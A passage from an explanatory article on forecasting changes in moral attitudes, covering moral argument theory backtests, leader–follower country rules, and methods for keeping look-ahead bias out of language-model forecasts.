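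| Position | Countries | Argument advantage | Change per decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homosexuality can be justified | 92 | 0.57 | +0.64 |
| Legal immigrants should have the same rights as citizens | 25 | 0.47 | −0.24 |
| Divorce can be justified | 93 | 0.44 | +0.36 |
| A woman may choose to be a single parent | 70 | 0.43 | +0.21 |
| Taking soft drugs can be justified | 45 | 0.23 | +0.53 |
| Suicide can be justified | 93 | 0.18 | +0.23 |
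| Adultery can be justified | 37 | 0.07 | −0.25 |
| Parents beating children can be justified | 35 | −0.28 | +0.14 |
| Men and women should follow traditional roles | 42 | −0.45 | −0.38 |

Strimling and colleagues discuss one clearly wrong prediction, about immigrants' rights. They suggest that growing migration raised economic and social worries, and the theory doesn't allow for changes in circumstances. The rise in acceptance of beating children deserves as much attention, because the Institute for Futures Studies has publicly predicted that approval of corporal punishment will soon be marginal worldwide.

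The predicted direction of change was right on 18 of the 21 questions where one side had an advantage of at least 0.18 and opinion moved. It was right on only one of the nine with a smaller advantage. A small advantage therefore seems to carry little information about direction.

### Ratings from people who know how it turned out

The people who rated the arguments in these studies all did so after most of the change had happened. People today have often heard the case for same-sex marriage made in terms of fairness, partly because that side was winning. In 1977 the singer Anita Bryant led Save Our Children, a successful campaign against a gay rights ordinance in Dade County, Florida. Her supporters would surely have said that concern about harm supported their own side. If raters in the 1970s would have given gay rights a smaller advantage than raters do now, then today's ratings partly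 reflect the outcome they are supposed to predict.

People can also pick arguments to suit a view they hold for other reasons. PsyPost's *New research shows people shift moral arguments to fit their stance* describes studies in which supporters and opponents of decriminalizing sex work both appealed to harm, but people's general concern about harm did not predict their position.

The researchers' main reply is that ratings hardly depend on who gives them. In *Different Populations Agree on Which Moral Arguments Underlie Which Opinions*, Vartanova, Eriksson and colleagues (2021) found that ratings within countries were about the same whether they came from women or men, the young or the old, or people who agreed or disagreed with the opinion. In the 2025 study, agreement between Greeks and Americans was 0.96 on a scale where 1 means identical ratings, and agreement between younger and older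 participants was 0.97. If people credited their own side with the better arguments, supporters and opponents would rate the arguments differently.

This answers the charge of partisan bias well but the charge of hindsight less well, since the raters in both age groups and both countries had lived through the same decades. Strimling and colleagues say that nobody has directly tested whether advantages stay the same over time. They cite the steadiness of opinion trends as indirect support, but steady trends support this only if arguments cause them, which is the claim in dispute.

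The forecasts for 2021 are a better defense, because the ratings were made before the outcomes. But ratings that only reflected past change would still predict future change whenever trends continued. To rule this out, argument advantage has to predict outcomes after the ratings more accurately than the trend line does, and so far it has done so only with the 14 questions removed. Another test would be to have readers classify the arguments in newspapers and pamphlets from before the forecast date and use those ratings instead of modern ones.

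### Argument advantage or a general liberal trend

Liberals rely mainly on harm, fairness and liberty, so the liberal side usually has the argument advantage. If opinion became more liberal for an unrelated reason, such as rising education or wealth, positions with the advantage would still gain support. Baldassarri and Park's *Was There a Culture War?* finds that Democrats and Republicans have both become more progressive on moral issues, with Democrats moving first. Moral argument theory predicts this pattern, but so do many explanations in which liberals adopt new views early and others follow.

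A general trend doesn't explain why some issues move faster than others. The researchers emphasize this and say they know of no other theory that has made specific predictions of global change issue by issue. Their published rates partly support their point. A rule that gave every advantaged position the same speed, regardless of the size of its advantage, would correlate at about 0.47 with the recorded changes, while the actual advantages correlate at about 0.66 on the same 32 questions (one question had an advantage of zero).

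Much of the difference comes from the extremes. The ten largest advantages among the WVS positions range from 0.18 for suicide to 0.57 for homosexuality. Seven of these ten positions moved at nearly the same speed, between 0.21 and 0.25 per decade. Single parenthood has more than twice the advantage of suicide but changed slightly more slowly. The questions cover different countries and years, which makes the comparison less exact. Homosexuality appears twice among the 33 questions, once from each survey, and without those two questions the overall correlation falls from 0.63 to about 0.53.

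The theory also tends to fail on the same issues as the simple rule that opinion becomes more liberal. For example, both would have wrongly predicted growing acceptance of adultery and of equal rights for immigrants, and less acceptance of beating children. They are easiest to tell apart on issues where the liberal side lacks the advantage in arguments. Requiring a police permit to buy a gun, which liberals tend to favor, appears to be one. Support for permits fell by 6.6 points between 2018 and 2021. The argument forecast correctly predicted a fall, though of only about a quarter of a point, while the liberal rule predicted a rise.

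## Forecasting from countries and groups that changed first

Trend lines need a long series of past readings, and moral argument theory needs people to rate the arguments. A forecaster with neither can look at countries or groups whose opinions have already changed and assume that others will follow.

The leader–follower rule takes a leading society's attitude now as the forecast for a follower some years later:

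follower's forecast for year t + L = leader's reading in year t

where L is the lag in years. Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, give WVS figures that can serve as a test. On a scale from 0 (never justifiable) to 1 (always justifiable), the average rating of homosexuality in 2000 was 0.49 in Canada and 0.29 in Hong Kong. A forecaster who chose Canada as the leader and a lag of twenty years would have predicted 0.49 for Hong Kong in 2020. The actual figure was 0.44. The rule missed by 0.05 and "no change" by 0.15, which gives a skill of 0.67.

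The rule would have failed with a lag of ten years. If Hong Kong's rating rose steadily, it was about 0.365 in 2010, so the same forecast of 0.49 would have had a skill of −0.67.

### Fixing the leader and the lag

Someone who tries five leaders and four lags has twenty forecasts to choose from, and one of them will probably be close. The tester therefore has to fix both the leader and the lag beforehand. The leader could be the country with the highest acceptance at the forecast date, and the lag could be the number of years since the leader was at the follower's current level. If the follower was at 0.29 in 2000 and Canada had been at 0.29 in 1980, the lag would be twenty years. This rule can't forecast further ahead than the lag, because that would require the leader's future readings, and it can't forecast the leader at all.

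Which country leads also depends on the issue. In King's College London's *A growing liberalisation* (2023), Sweden comes first among about two dozen countries in accepting homosexuality (81%) and divorce (79%), but only 6% of Swedes find prostitution justifiable, compared with 17% in the UK and 27% in Australia. Leading countries can be overtaken, too. Acceptance of euthanasia in Germany changed little for decades and was only 26% in 2008, but by 2017 it had jumped to 57%, higher than in Australia, where acceptance had stopped rising in 2005.

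A single pair of countries proves little, so the next table uses one leader, the Netherlands, to forecast nine followers. It shows the share of people who rate homosexuality from 1 to 4 on the WVS's ten-point scale, meaning never or rarely justified. The Dutch share was 34% in 1984, so the rule forecasts 34% for every follower in 2022. Our World in Data's *Homophobic attitudes have fallen in Western Europe and the United States* gives the figures for the first four countries, and its companion piece, *Hostility toward homosexuality remains common in many of the world's largest countries*, gives those for the other five.

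| Follower | Earlier reading | 2022 | Rule's error | "No change" error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 75% (1984) | 28% | 6 | 47 |
| Spain | 70% (1984) | 19% | 15 | 51 |
| Great Britain | 61% (1984) | 15% | 19 | 46 |
| Sweden | 48% (1984) | 9% | 25 | 39 |
| India | 52% (2004) | 65% | 31 | 13 |
| Russia | 71% (2004) | 75% | 41 | 4 |
| China | 87% (2004) | 83% | 49 | 4 |
| Pakistan | 100% (2004) | 91% | 57 | 9 |
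| Indonesia | 98% (2004) | 93% | 59 | 5 |

The rule's skill is 0.64 for the four Western countries and −0.39 for all nine, although "no change" has an unfair advantage in the last five rows because it starts from a reading taken twenty years later. A tester who picked followers only from Western Europe and North America would conclude that the rule works well.

The lag is approximate because, according to Our World in Data's *Share of people who think homosexuality is never or rarely justified* (2025), the chart years are the last years of each survey wave, and the "2022" wave began in 2017. The latest American interviews are from 2017, so the lag for the United States is closer to 35 years than 38. The comparison also assumes measurement invariance, meaning that people in all ten countries understand the question in the same way.

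### Economic development as a shared cause

Countries might follow one another without contact if the same cause reaches them at different times. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel think economic development is such a cause. In their revised version of modernization theory, industrialization tends to make values more secular. The later move to a service economy, along with greater economic security, makes people more concerned with self-expression and more tolerant of outsiders. They don't expect all countries to end up alike, because a Protestant, Islamic or communist past has a lasting effect.

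*Exploring the Unknown* (Inglehart and Welzel, 2005) tested how well a few facts about each of 64 societies could predict its position on a map of values. One axis runs from traditional to secular values and the other from survival to self-expression, and most scores lie between −2 and 2. The model used income per head five years earlier, the share of workers in industry or services, years of communist rule, and a constant for each cultural zone. Its average error for the 1999–2001 surveys was about 0.36. For the twelve societies that the World Values Survey had not covered before, the average error was 0.34, compared with 0.99 for guessing the average score every time.

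This evidence is weaker than it sounds. Inglehart and Welzel took the zone constants mostly from earlier surveys, but they appear to have fitted the other weights to the same 64 scores they then predicted, including those of the twelve new societies. They compared the model with random guesses and the overall average, but not with a forecast of no change, which they could have made for the other 52 societies.

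Predicting where a country stands is also easier than predicting how it will change. The model's estimates of the share of people who think men have more right to a job than women when jobs are scarce were off by an average of 10.3 points. That is accurate enough to be useful for a country with no surveys. But a typical GSS attitude moves by less than two points in five years, so an error of ten points would hide the change. The worst prediction was for Sweden, which was far more secular and more focused on self-expression than the model predicted from its wealth and history.

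Inglehart and Welzel then published forecasts for 122 societies before the 2005–06 surveys. For countries with earlier data, they started from the previous scores and added a trend.

### Imitation, contact and pressure

Countries also copy one another. *Lingering seeds of the sexual revolution* (2011) describes a study by the sociologist David Frank and his co-authors, who compiled the sex-crime laws of 194 countries from 1945 to 2005. They found that laws on sodomy and adultery loosened as the prevailing model of society shifted towards the individual. About 70 countries repealed their sodomy laws between 1950 and 2012. Imitation could explain such a worldwide trend, but so could countries responding separately to rising wealth, and we can't distinguish these explanations from the dates alone.

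Laws are a poor substitute for opinion when backtesting these forecasts. In 1967 the US Supreme Court struck down bans on interracial marriage in the sixteen states that still had them. A forecaster who expected those states to follow the others would have been right about the law in all sixteen, but a year later only 20% of Americans approved of such marriages.

Contact between people might spread attitudes more directly. Migrants take ideas home, and foreign films and websites show other ways of living. Jackson and Medvedev find little evidence that foreign media change values, since people often prefer programs from their own country or region. They do cite research that found more educated people around the world were culturally closer to Americans. Other work they cite found that EU members' values grew more alike over time while diverging from those of Central Asia.

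### Evidence against a single path

Jackson and Medvedev tested whether countries' values were converging, using answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. They used the 40 value questions that the WVS had asked in every wave and rescaled the answers to run from 0 to 1. Their first measure, *value variation*, is the standard deviation of the country averages on one question. Their second, *value distinctiveness*, is how far a country's averages lie from the global median, averaged over the 40 questions. Both measures rose over time, and countries moved apart on 27 of the 40 questions.

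Countries diverged most consistently on the acceptability of homosexuality, euthanasia, divorce, prostitution, suicide and abortion, and on the importance of obedience in children. Variation between countries rose by 141% for homosexuality, 94% for prostitution, 61% for euthanasia and 42% for obedience. Most of the increase came from rich Western countries moving away from the rest, while averages in Asia and Africa hardly changed. In Europe, richer countries had more distinctive values, but Jackson and Medvedev found no significant link between income and distinctiveness in Asia or Africa, where they had fewer countries to compare.

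The divergence held in the 18 countries with at least five waves of data, and in a fixed set of 33 countries, whose values were further apart in the 2000s and 2010s than in the 1990s. This suggests that it did not arise only because the WVS added more varied countries over the years. The result also held after a correction for neighboring countries' influence on one another (Galton's problem).

Divergence is compatible with the leader–follower rule. If every country goes through the same S-shaped rise at different times, the gaps widen while the leaders are moving fastest and narrow once the leaders slow down. Jackson and Medvedev give Canada and Hong Kong as an example of divergence, because the gap between them grew from 0.20 to 0.30. But Hong Kong in 2020 was close to where Canada had been in 2000. The divergence also slowed in the later waves, as it would if the followers were starting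 to catch up.

Movement in opposite directions is much harder to explain in this way. When the WVS first asked, 39% of Australians and 32% of Pakistanis named obedience as an important quality in children. By the latest surveys, the Australian figure had fallen to 18% and the Pakistani figure had risen to 49%. Rejection of homosexuality in India in 2004 was at about the same level as in Sweden in 1984, but it then rose by 13 points in India. The claim that India and Pakistan will change direction later cannot be proved wrong unless the rule specifies a fixed lag.

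Other studies, including the 94-society test of moral argument theory, find more movement in a common direction. Smith, Son and Kim (2014), in *Public Attitudes Towards Homosexuality and Gay Rights Across Time and Countries*, report that 90% of the countries surveyed became more accepting of homosexuality over twenty years. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (2025) bases the conclusion in its title on 150 norms of everyday behavior and 25,422 participants in 90 societies. But forecasting with this rule also requires the speed of change. Two surveys that Smith and colleagues used give different worldwide rates for the rise in acceptance, 0.2 and 0.9 points a year. A follower twenty points behind would take 100 years to reach the leader's present level at the first rate and 22 years at the second.

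Jackson and Medvedev's results suggest how to choose a better country to forecast from. The link between geographic closeness and similar values roughly doubled over the seven waves, from 0.16 to 0.35, and similar income and religion also mattered. A forecaster might therefore do better with a neighbor of similar wealth and faith than with Sweden. This can still fail, since 44% of people in Japan find homosexuality justifiable but only 3% in South Korea do. *Public Support for Gay Rights Across Countries and Over Time* provides yearly estimates for 118 countries, some going back as far as 51 years, so a tester could use it to estimate lags between countries in one period and check them in the next.

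### Backlash

In some places, the example of countries that changed first may push opinion the other way. University of South Dakota's *USD sociologist finds attitudes towards gays have grown more accepting* describes a study by the sociologist Roberts of attitudes between 1981 and 2012. Acceptance generally grew faster in countries more exposed to the international flow of ideas, but not in highly religious ones. Roberts thinks people there were likely to reject pro-gay ideas. Leaders in Africa and the Middle East have called homosexuality a decadent Western import. Russia banned "propaganda" for it among minors in 2013, and Uganda introduced the death penalty for some homosexual acts in 2023.

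These cases mean that forecasters should assume contact with a country that changed first can slow or reverse a change as well as speed it up. They don't prove that foreign influence caused the hostility, since governments may have used the West as an excuse for laws they wanted anyway.

### The young, graduates and liberals

The same rule can be applied within a country by treating young people as the leaders. Inglehart made a real forecast this way in 1971. In surveys from six West European societies, older people mostly valued economic and physical security, while younger people were more likely to put autonomy and self-expression first. He suggested that the whole culture was shifting. In *Changing Values among Western Publics 1970–2006*, he evaluated the forecast himself after more than 35 years and concluded that the predicted changes had occurred.

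According to Sexuality Policy Watch's summary of a report by Smith and colleagues, in 98% of the countries covered, people under 30 were more likely than those over 65 to see nothing wrong with same-sex relations, by an average of 23.4 points.

In Britain, the views of young adults in 1981 showed the direction of later change in attitudes to homosexuality but greatly understated its size. King's College London counts ratings of 8 to 10 as "justifiable", and by that measure acceptance rose from 12% in 1981 to 66% in 2022. Among baby boomers, who were the young adults of 1981, it was at most 21% that year. A forecast that the whole country would reach that level would have had a skill of no more than 0.17. The generation born before the war went from 7% to 44%, more than twice the baby boomers' 1981 level.

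Forecasts based on youth opinion can also get the direction of change wrong. In 1978, 47% of American baby boomers wanted marijuana to be legal, according to a 2013 Pew Research Center analysis. Anyone who expected the country to follow them would have forecast growing support, but by 1990 only 17% of the boomers themselves were in favor. The same forecast would have been right over forty years, since national support reached two-thirds by 2018.

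Graduates and liberals are harder to use because the membership of these groups changes. University graduates were a small minority in 1981 and are far more numerous now, so their average view may shift because different people have degrees. Someone who comes to support gay rights may start calling herself a liberal, which can make liberals look like leaders even if they persuaded nobody. Still, there is some evidence that other groups follow them. In 2022, 55% of Britain's Conservative voters found homosexuality justifiable, compared with 33% of the whole country in 2009. In the United States, however, Republicans have recently moved away from Democrats on same-sex marriage, after years of moving in the same direction.

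### What a correct forecast proves

A correct forecast from the leader–follower rule shows that the follower ended up where the leader had been. People in the follower may have weighed the same arguments and reached the same conclusion. Or they may have copied a richer neighbor, or their government may have changed the law to join an alliance, with opinion adjusting afterwards. The rule makes the same forecast in each case, so its score doesn't show which of these happened.

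The leader can also be the less enlightened party. Britain's colonial administrators wrote bans on homosexual acts into the criminal codes of many colonies. A Victorian forecaster who took Britain as the leader would have predicted those laws correctly, and some of them outlasted the empire by decades. *British Colonialism and the Criminalization of Homosexuality* recounts that in 2010 a court in Malawi convicted a gay couple of "unnatural acts", which carried up to fourteen years in prison. Britain had begun to repeal its own ban in 1967.

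## Keeping later knowledge out of a modern language model's forecast

The forecasting rules described so far use only the figures a tester gives them. A language model also draws on its training data, which causes look-ahead bias when the data include material from after the forecast date.

Suppose a tester tells a current model that it is 1990 and asks whether most Americans will support same-sex marriage in 2022. The model's training data include survey reports and news stories that give the outcome. They also include later histories of the period, which give early campaigners a lot of space because those campaigners won. Much ordinary writing also takes the outcome for granted, as when a wedding announcement mentions a man's husband without comment. A model could get the right answer from such writing even if its makers had removed every survey result.

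A small amount of this information can help a lot, as Zhang and Stadie (2026) show in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*. They assume that leaked information moves a forecast part of the way towards the outcome:

forecast = (1 − w) × honest forecast + w × outcome

Here w runs from 0 (no leakage) to 1 (the model gives the memorized answer). Leakage shrinks the error to (1 − w) times its original size, so the Brier score, which squares the error, falls by a proportion of w × (2 − w). The forecaster who gave majority support a 5% chance in 1988 scored 0.90. With w at 0.5, the forecast becomes 52.5% and the score 0.23, which is 75% better. The skill formula for percentages doesn't square the errors, so leakage has a smaller effect on it. Even so, moving the 1988 forecast of 30% halfway to the true figure doubles its skill from 0.33 to 0.66.

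Zhang and Stadie tested the idea by training two copies of one model on the same news-style documents about 988 forecasting questions, but with the outcomes removed from one copy's documents. The copy that saw the outcomes had a better Brier score, by about 0.01 on questions with one document each and by 0.063 on questions with 64. At 64 documents, the advantage was 0.128 on the hardest fifth of the questions and 0.010 on the easiest fifth. Leakage therefore matters most for outcomes that surprised people at the time and that later writers covered heavily, and same-sex marriage is among the clearest examples in the GSS.

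### Preference training and questions written with hindsight

After the initial training, companies usually tune a model using people's ratings of its answers. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out that a stated knowledge cutoff may cover only the initial training data, so later ratings can leak a little information about the future. The leak is probably small for questions of fact, but it may be larger for moral questions because raters in the 2020s are likely to prefer answers that fit the morals of the 2020s. A model tuned this way may lean towards present-day positions in a forecast from 1990, and it will score well wherever opinion later moved towards them. The same lean can lower its score where opinion moved the other way. If the raters mostly oppose the death penalty, the model would do badly on a forecast from 1966, when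 support was about to rise for 28 years.

The questions can also reveal their own answers. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a question asked in 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A forecaster who sees it in a 2025 backtest can deduce that the answer is "no", because the question has already been resolved and she would not have turned 100 until 2026. They found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one forecasting benchmark, and at least 10% in another, needed no forecasting for reasons like this. In a third benchmark, whose writers had based the questions on later news reports, even weak classifiers got over 80% of the yes-or-no questions right.

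A moral backtest has the same weakness if the people writing its questions know what changed. Hardly anyone in 1990 would have asked whether most Americans would soon support same-sex marriage, so a model could infer from the question that something happened. Modern terms such as "marriage equality" are another hint. Using every moral question from the base-year questionnaire, in its original wording, largely avoids both problems.

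A search engine restricted to old pages can also leak later knowledge to the model. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" among pages dated before 2020 and got results about American politics, although the date had no special political meaning until the attack on the Capitol in 2021. Some pages had the wrong date, while others were old but ranked highly, probably because of what happened later. A search for pre-1990 writing on gay marriage would probably favor Andrew Sullivan's 1989 essay arguing for it, though few people at the time would have picked that essay as a sign of the future.

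### Telling the model to ignore later events

The easiest remedy is to instruct the model to use only information from before the forecast date. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, using nine models and 477 questions from forecasting tournaments. The outcomes of 201 questions came before every model's knowledge cutoff, and the outcomes of the other 276 came after. The researchers told the models to use nothing from after January 1, 2023. If the instruction had worked, the models should have been about equally accurate on both sets, but it closed only 48% of the gap in accuracy between the sets. It closed 91% of the gap for business questions and 33% for politics and geopolitics, which are closer to moral change.

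The second set may simply have been harder. To check, Li and colleagues compared two models on the same questions from late 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered that period, had a Brier score of 0.136, and GPT-5.1, whose data did not, had 0.204. On questions that neither model's training data could have covered, GPT-5.1 did slightly better, so DeepSeek-V3.2's lead on the late-2024 questions is unlikely to come from greater general ability.

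Reading a model's explanation does not reveal the leak. Three of the nine models had extra training in step-by-step reasoning, and 98.8% of their explanations did not mention later events. Yet these three had a larger gap between the two sets of questions than the other six.

*Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) helps explain why instructions to ignore later knowledge fail. It reports that models changed their answers as instructed about 82.5% of the time for direct facts, such as who was president, and 70% of the time for the meanings of words. When the later event affected the answer only indirectly, the rate was 19.2%. For instance, a model told it is 2018 should say the Tokyo Olympics will be held in 2020, because the pandemic that delayed them has not happened yet. Most forecasts of moral change involve indirect effects like this one.

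Reasoning models did much better on the indirect questions. DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer about 70% of the time and OpenAI's o3 about half the time. This is compatible with Li and colleagues' finding because the two studies measured different things. A model can switch its answer when told to and still give probabilities that lean towards what happened. For a backtest, the accuracy of the probabilities is the better measure. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) describes a newer prompting method that also reduces leakage but "cannot guarantee true forgetting".

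### Removing names and dates

Finance researchers sometimes replace a company's name with a neutral label so that the model can't match a headline to a remembered event. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, consider this a partial fix, since other details can still point to the event. Removing names can also change the score for reasons unrelated to memory. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *Reading or Remembering?*, cite an experiment in which removing company names improved a model's trading results even for dates its training data covered, apparently because the names had distracted the model more than they had helped it.

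Deleting identifying details hardly works for moral questions. A tester can delete "United States" and "1990", but not "same-sex marriage", because that is what the question is about. Deleting the country and year also removes information that an honest forecaster needs.

### Using only outcomes after the cutoff

A model can't have memorized an event that happened after its training ended. But stated training cutoffs are not exact. OpenAI gives October 2023 as the cutoff for a 2024 version of GPT-4o. When Paleka and colleagues told the model that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that month, though it might have guessed it from earlier reports. They suggest leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff or, more safely, using only outcomes from after the model's release. Even then, the company may later add recent facts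 to the standing instructions that accompany every conversation.

Some researchers test for leakage by comparing a model's scores on outcomes from before and after its cutoff, taking better scores on the earlier ones as a sign of leakage. Zhang and Stadie show that this comparison can mislead. They scored five leading models only on questions settled at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so none of the outcomes could have leaked. Four of the five still did better on the earlier questions, by 0.044 to 0.061 in Brier score. A model's training data legitimately contains more information about the months just after its cutoff than about later ones, which can produce the same difference in scores as leakage.

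One solution is to subtract the change in a similar model that is clean on the same questions:

leakage = target's advantage on early questions − control's advantage on early questions

The control model has to be similar to the model being tested. When Zhang and Stadie used the much weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo as the control, their leakage estimate for one model rose to 0.055, although a better-matched control showed no significant leakage. Another method is to look for a sudden drop in accuracy exactly at the training cutoff. They found a drop of 0.078 for GPT-5.5. They found no clear drop for other recent forecasting models, but their tests would have missed any smaller than roughly 0.05 to 0.11. This method needs many outcomes on both sides of the cutoff, and the General Social Survey (GSS) produces far too few, with one batch about every two years.

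### Measuring what the model has memorized

Gao and colleagues' Lookahead Propensity score estimates how much a model has memorized about each case. They give the model a company's name and a date, with no news, and ask whether the share price went up or down that day. The model may also answer "unknown". Before producing a word, a language model computes a probability for each possible one, and the score adds up two of these:

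Lookahead Propensity = P(up) + P(down)

On July 28, 2020, the camera company Kodak announced a large government loan to make drug ingredients, and its shares rose by about 318% the next day. Given only the company and the date of the rise, Meta's model Llama-3.3-70B gave "up" a probability of about 0.9999. The score averaged about 0.88 for dates in 2020 and, as it should, was far lower for dates after the model's training data ended, not exceeding 0.0001 on any of 7,806 queries about 2024.

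The researchers then found that the model's forecasts from news headlines were more accurate where this score was high. An increase of one standard deviation in the score strengthened the link between forecast and return by about 32%. In a similar test on company investment, the figure was 12%. The method detects the bias but does not remove it.

The score needs adapting for attitudes. Whether a share price rises tomorrow is close to a coin toss, so if a model answers confidently without seeing any news, that suggests it remembers the outcome. But a model with no data after 2010 could confidently predict that support for same-sex marriage would rise between 2010 and 2018, because support had already been rising for two decades.

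Arunkumar and colleagues found a similar effect in economic data. They gave models a date and asked whether the American economy grew by more than 2% that quarter. They scored the answers by AUC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen strong quarter above a randomly chosen weak one. Guessing gives 0.5. A model with data only up to 2011 scored 0.64 overall, and 0.60 on the quarters from 2012 to 2024, which it could not have memorized. They therefore recommend comparing a model suspected of memorizing the outcomes with models that can't have seen them, on the same questions, rather than with chance. By that standard, six of the seven modern models they tested showed signs of memorization.

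### Adjusting the output

Merchant and Levy propose leaving the large model as it is and correcting its answers. Their method, in *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias in LLMs* (2025), uses two small models, one tuned on text to keep (say, from before 1990) and the other on text to forget. At each step, a model gives every possible next word a numerical score, which it then converts into a probability. The method changes these scores:

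adjusted score = large model's score + α × (early small model's score − late small model's score)

The tester chooses α, the strength of the correction. Suppose the large model gives an 80% chance that a majority will support some reform, the late small model gives 70% and the early one 20%. The adjusted forecast is 30% with α at 1 and 57% with α at 0.5. A tester who sets α after seeing the outcome can therefore get almost any score.

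Merchant and Levy tested the method on company takeovers that Google's Gemma 3 had memorized. It significantly reduced how often the model named the real targets, with almost no loss of general ability. But the method can become unstable if the small models format their answers differently from the large one, and it works only as well as the small models capture the difference between the two periods. Merchant and Levy did not test it on moral attitudes. Unlike a takeover, which is a single fact, a change in moral outlook affects the wording of millions of sentences.

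### Models with dated training data

The most thorough way to keep out later knowledge is to train a series of models, each only on text from before a different date. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) introduces ChronoGPT-Instruct, which has a version with a cutoff at the end of each year from 1999 to 2024. The developers asked each version to complete lists of presidents and sentences about major events. No version correctly completed an item from after its cutoff, while most answers about earlier items were right.

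DatedGPT is a similar series of twelve versions with cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. Yan, Tang and colleagues (*DATEDGPT*, 2026) sorted web pages by the date a program copied them, because the date of writing is often unknown. A page copied in 2015 may date from the 1990s, but it can't contain anything written after 2015.

Both teams also had to teach their models to follow instructions, which usually requires recent examples. He and colleagues used more than 425,000 existing examples, some of them written by GPT-3, and had GPT-4.1 remove any that mentioned something new or newly important since 1999. That filter can catch a reference to TikTok, but it could easily miss an answer that uses only old words to talk about gay people as someone would in 2023. Yan and colleagues' approach is safer for moral questions because it limited each example to words from a document of the right period, plus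 common function words. However, recent models still chose the documents and wrote the examples.

The main drawback of training a model only on text from before a cutoff date is that the model is weaker. ChronoGPT-Instruct's versions won only 13% to 17% of comparisons with a similarly small chat model trained on about 31 times as much text. If such a model forecasts attitudes badly, it may be because the model is weak, not because the change was unpredictable. The available cutoffs also limit how far ahead a test can forecast. The 1999 version of ChronoGPT-Instruct could forecast the 2018 GSS nineteen years ahead, but the earliest DatedGPT could forecast it only five years ahead. Longer tests need models with earlier cutoffs, such as those whose training data end before 1931.

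### Finding where a model's information stops

A tester can check a claimed cutoff by measuring *perplexity*, which is how poorly a model predicts a piece of text:

perplexity = exp(−average log probability of each word)

If a model gives each actual word a probability of 0.05, its perplexity is 20, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words. The tester collects similar texts, such as news headlines, from every quarter and plots the model's perplexity on them over time. Text from periods in the training data should be easier to predict, so perplexity should start rising at the cutoff. Yan and colleagues found that it did so around 2020 for the DatedGPT version with a 2020 cutoff, and they found the same pattern in the other versions. The rise fits an earlier finding in *Mind the Gap* (2021) that language models do worse on text from further past their training period.

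However, perplexity is an average, so a few stray documents from later years would hardly affect the curve. In Zhang and Stadie's experiment, even one document per question improved the forecasts. The date when the training data end can also differ by subject. Arunkumar and colleagues searched OLMo-2's training data for documents from the Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee and found that the latest dated from November 2022, a year before the model's official cutoff. A tester should therefore draw the curve for texts about moral issues as well as for general news. The test also misses preference training, which can change a model's answers without adding any later news.

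### How large the bias is

Most measurements come from finance. In the DatedGPT study, the models rated headlines as good, bad or neutral for a company's share price. For models with no access to later text, a one-standard-deviation increase in the rating went with a next-day return 28.3 basis points higher (a basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point). For the 2024 version, which had seen later text, the figure was 33.0. Yan and colleagues also tested how much the difference between the two sets of ratings added to the prediction, and found 26.4 basis points per standard deviation. That figure comes from a separate calculation, so it doesn't mean the bias nearly doubled the 28.3-point result.

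| Study | Task | Result without later text | Result with later text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues | Share prices, same model series | 28.3 basis points | 33.0 basis points |
| He and colleagues | Trading on news, different models | Sharpe ratio of 0.95 | Sharpe ratio of 1.53 and 1.76 |
| Arunkumar and colleagues | Current economic growth | – | Error changed by a few percent, too little for the test to confirm |

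The Sharpe ratio is an investment's return relative to its ups and downs. The comparison by He and colleagues overstates the bias if the other models were also more capable, as they probably were. Weak models may show little bias because they can't use what was in their training text. Yan and colleagues found no significant advantage from later text when they ran their test on ChronoGPT, and attributed this to its generally weak performance.

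The sizes of the bias found for share prices may not apply to attitudes. Far more is written about a famous moral change than about a typical company's share price on a given day, so the bias could be much larger for same-sex marriage than for shares. It could be close to zero for a little-discussed question, such as whether cloning animals is wrong. The effects of preference training on moral questions also have no real equivalent for share prices. However, language models often fail to track recorded changes in attitudes, which might limit how much they gain from having read about them.

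Bias from later knowledge will also be harder to measure in attitude forecasts, because there are fewer independent cases. Yan and colleagues had over 61,000 observations. Arunkumar and colleagues had 50 quarters of economic data, and could reliably detect a bias only if it changed the error by at least about 9% to 13%. Forty related survey questions may amount to about three independent cases, so finding no significant bias in a backtest of attitude forecasts is only weak evidence that there is none.

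### Registering forecasts before a survey comes out

Paleka and colleagues regard forecasts of events that have not yet happened as the gold standard. For moral attitudes, researchers can deposit a model's forecasts in a public archive before a new GSS or WVS wave comes out, as Strimling's group did for the 2021 GSS. The model then cannot have learned the results from its training data.

If the GSS keeps to its two-year schedule, its next round after 2024 will be in 2026. The next WVS wave is the eighth, following the one that began in 2017. Schedules slip, and national teams may publish their own results before the combined data appear, so the tester has to confirm on the day of registration that no results are out for the relevant countries.

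The drawback is a short horizon. At the GSS average of 0.34 points a year, a typical attitude moves by about 0.7 points between 2024 and 2026. The margin of error for a change between two surveys of 3,000 people is about 2.5 points on an evenly divided question, so it would be hard to distinguish a perfect forecast from a forecast of no change. In a country surveyed in 2017 and again in 2026, an attitude moving at the same rate would shift about three points over the nine years. The tester can also register forecasts for 2036, but can't check them until then.

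Even a registered forecast may be copied, because a language model's training data may include the GSS forecasts that Strimling's group published. A tester should compare the model's forecasts with these, since a close match would add little evidence of independent skill. Paleka and colleagues also warn that a forecaster can top a ranking by betting everything on one scenario. A forecaster who assumes that the recent conservative turn on sexual morality will continue, and answers every question accordingly, will do very well or very badly on the whole set, so a tester can't distinguish this strategy from skill using a single wave.

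Registered forecasts and dated models are therefore worth using together. Registered forecasts test the best current models over a few years, and the outcome can't be in their training data. Dated models are weaker, but they allow tests over one or two decades.

### A protocol that a reviewer could check

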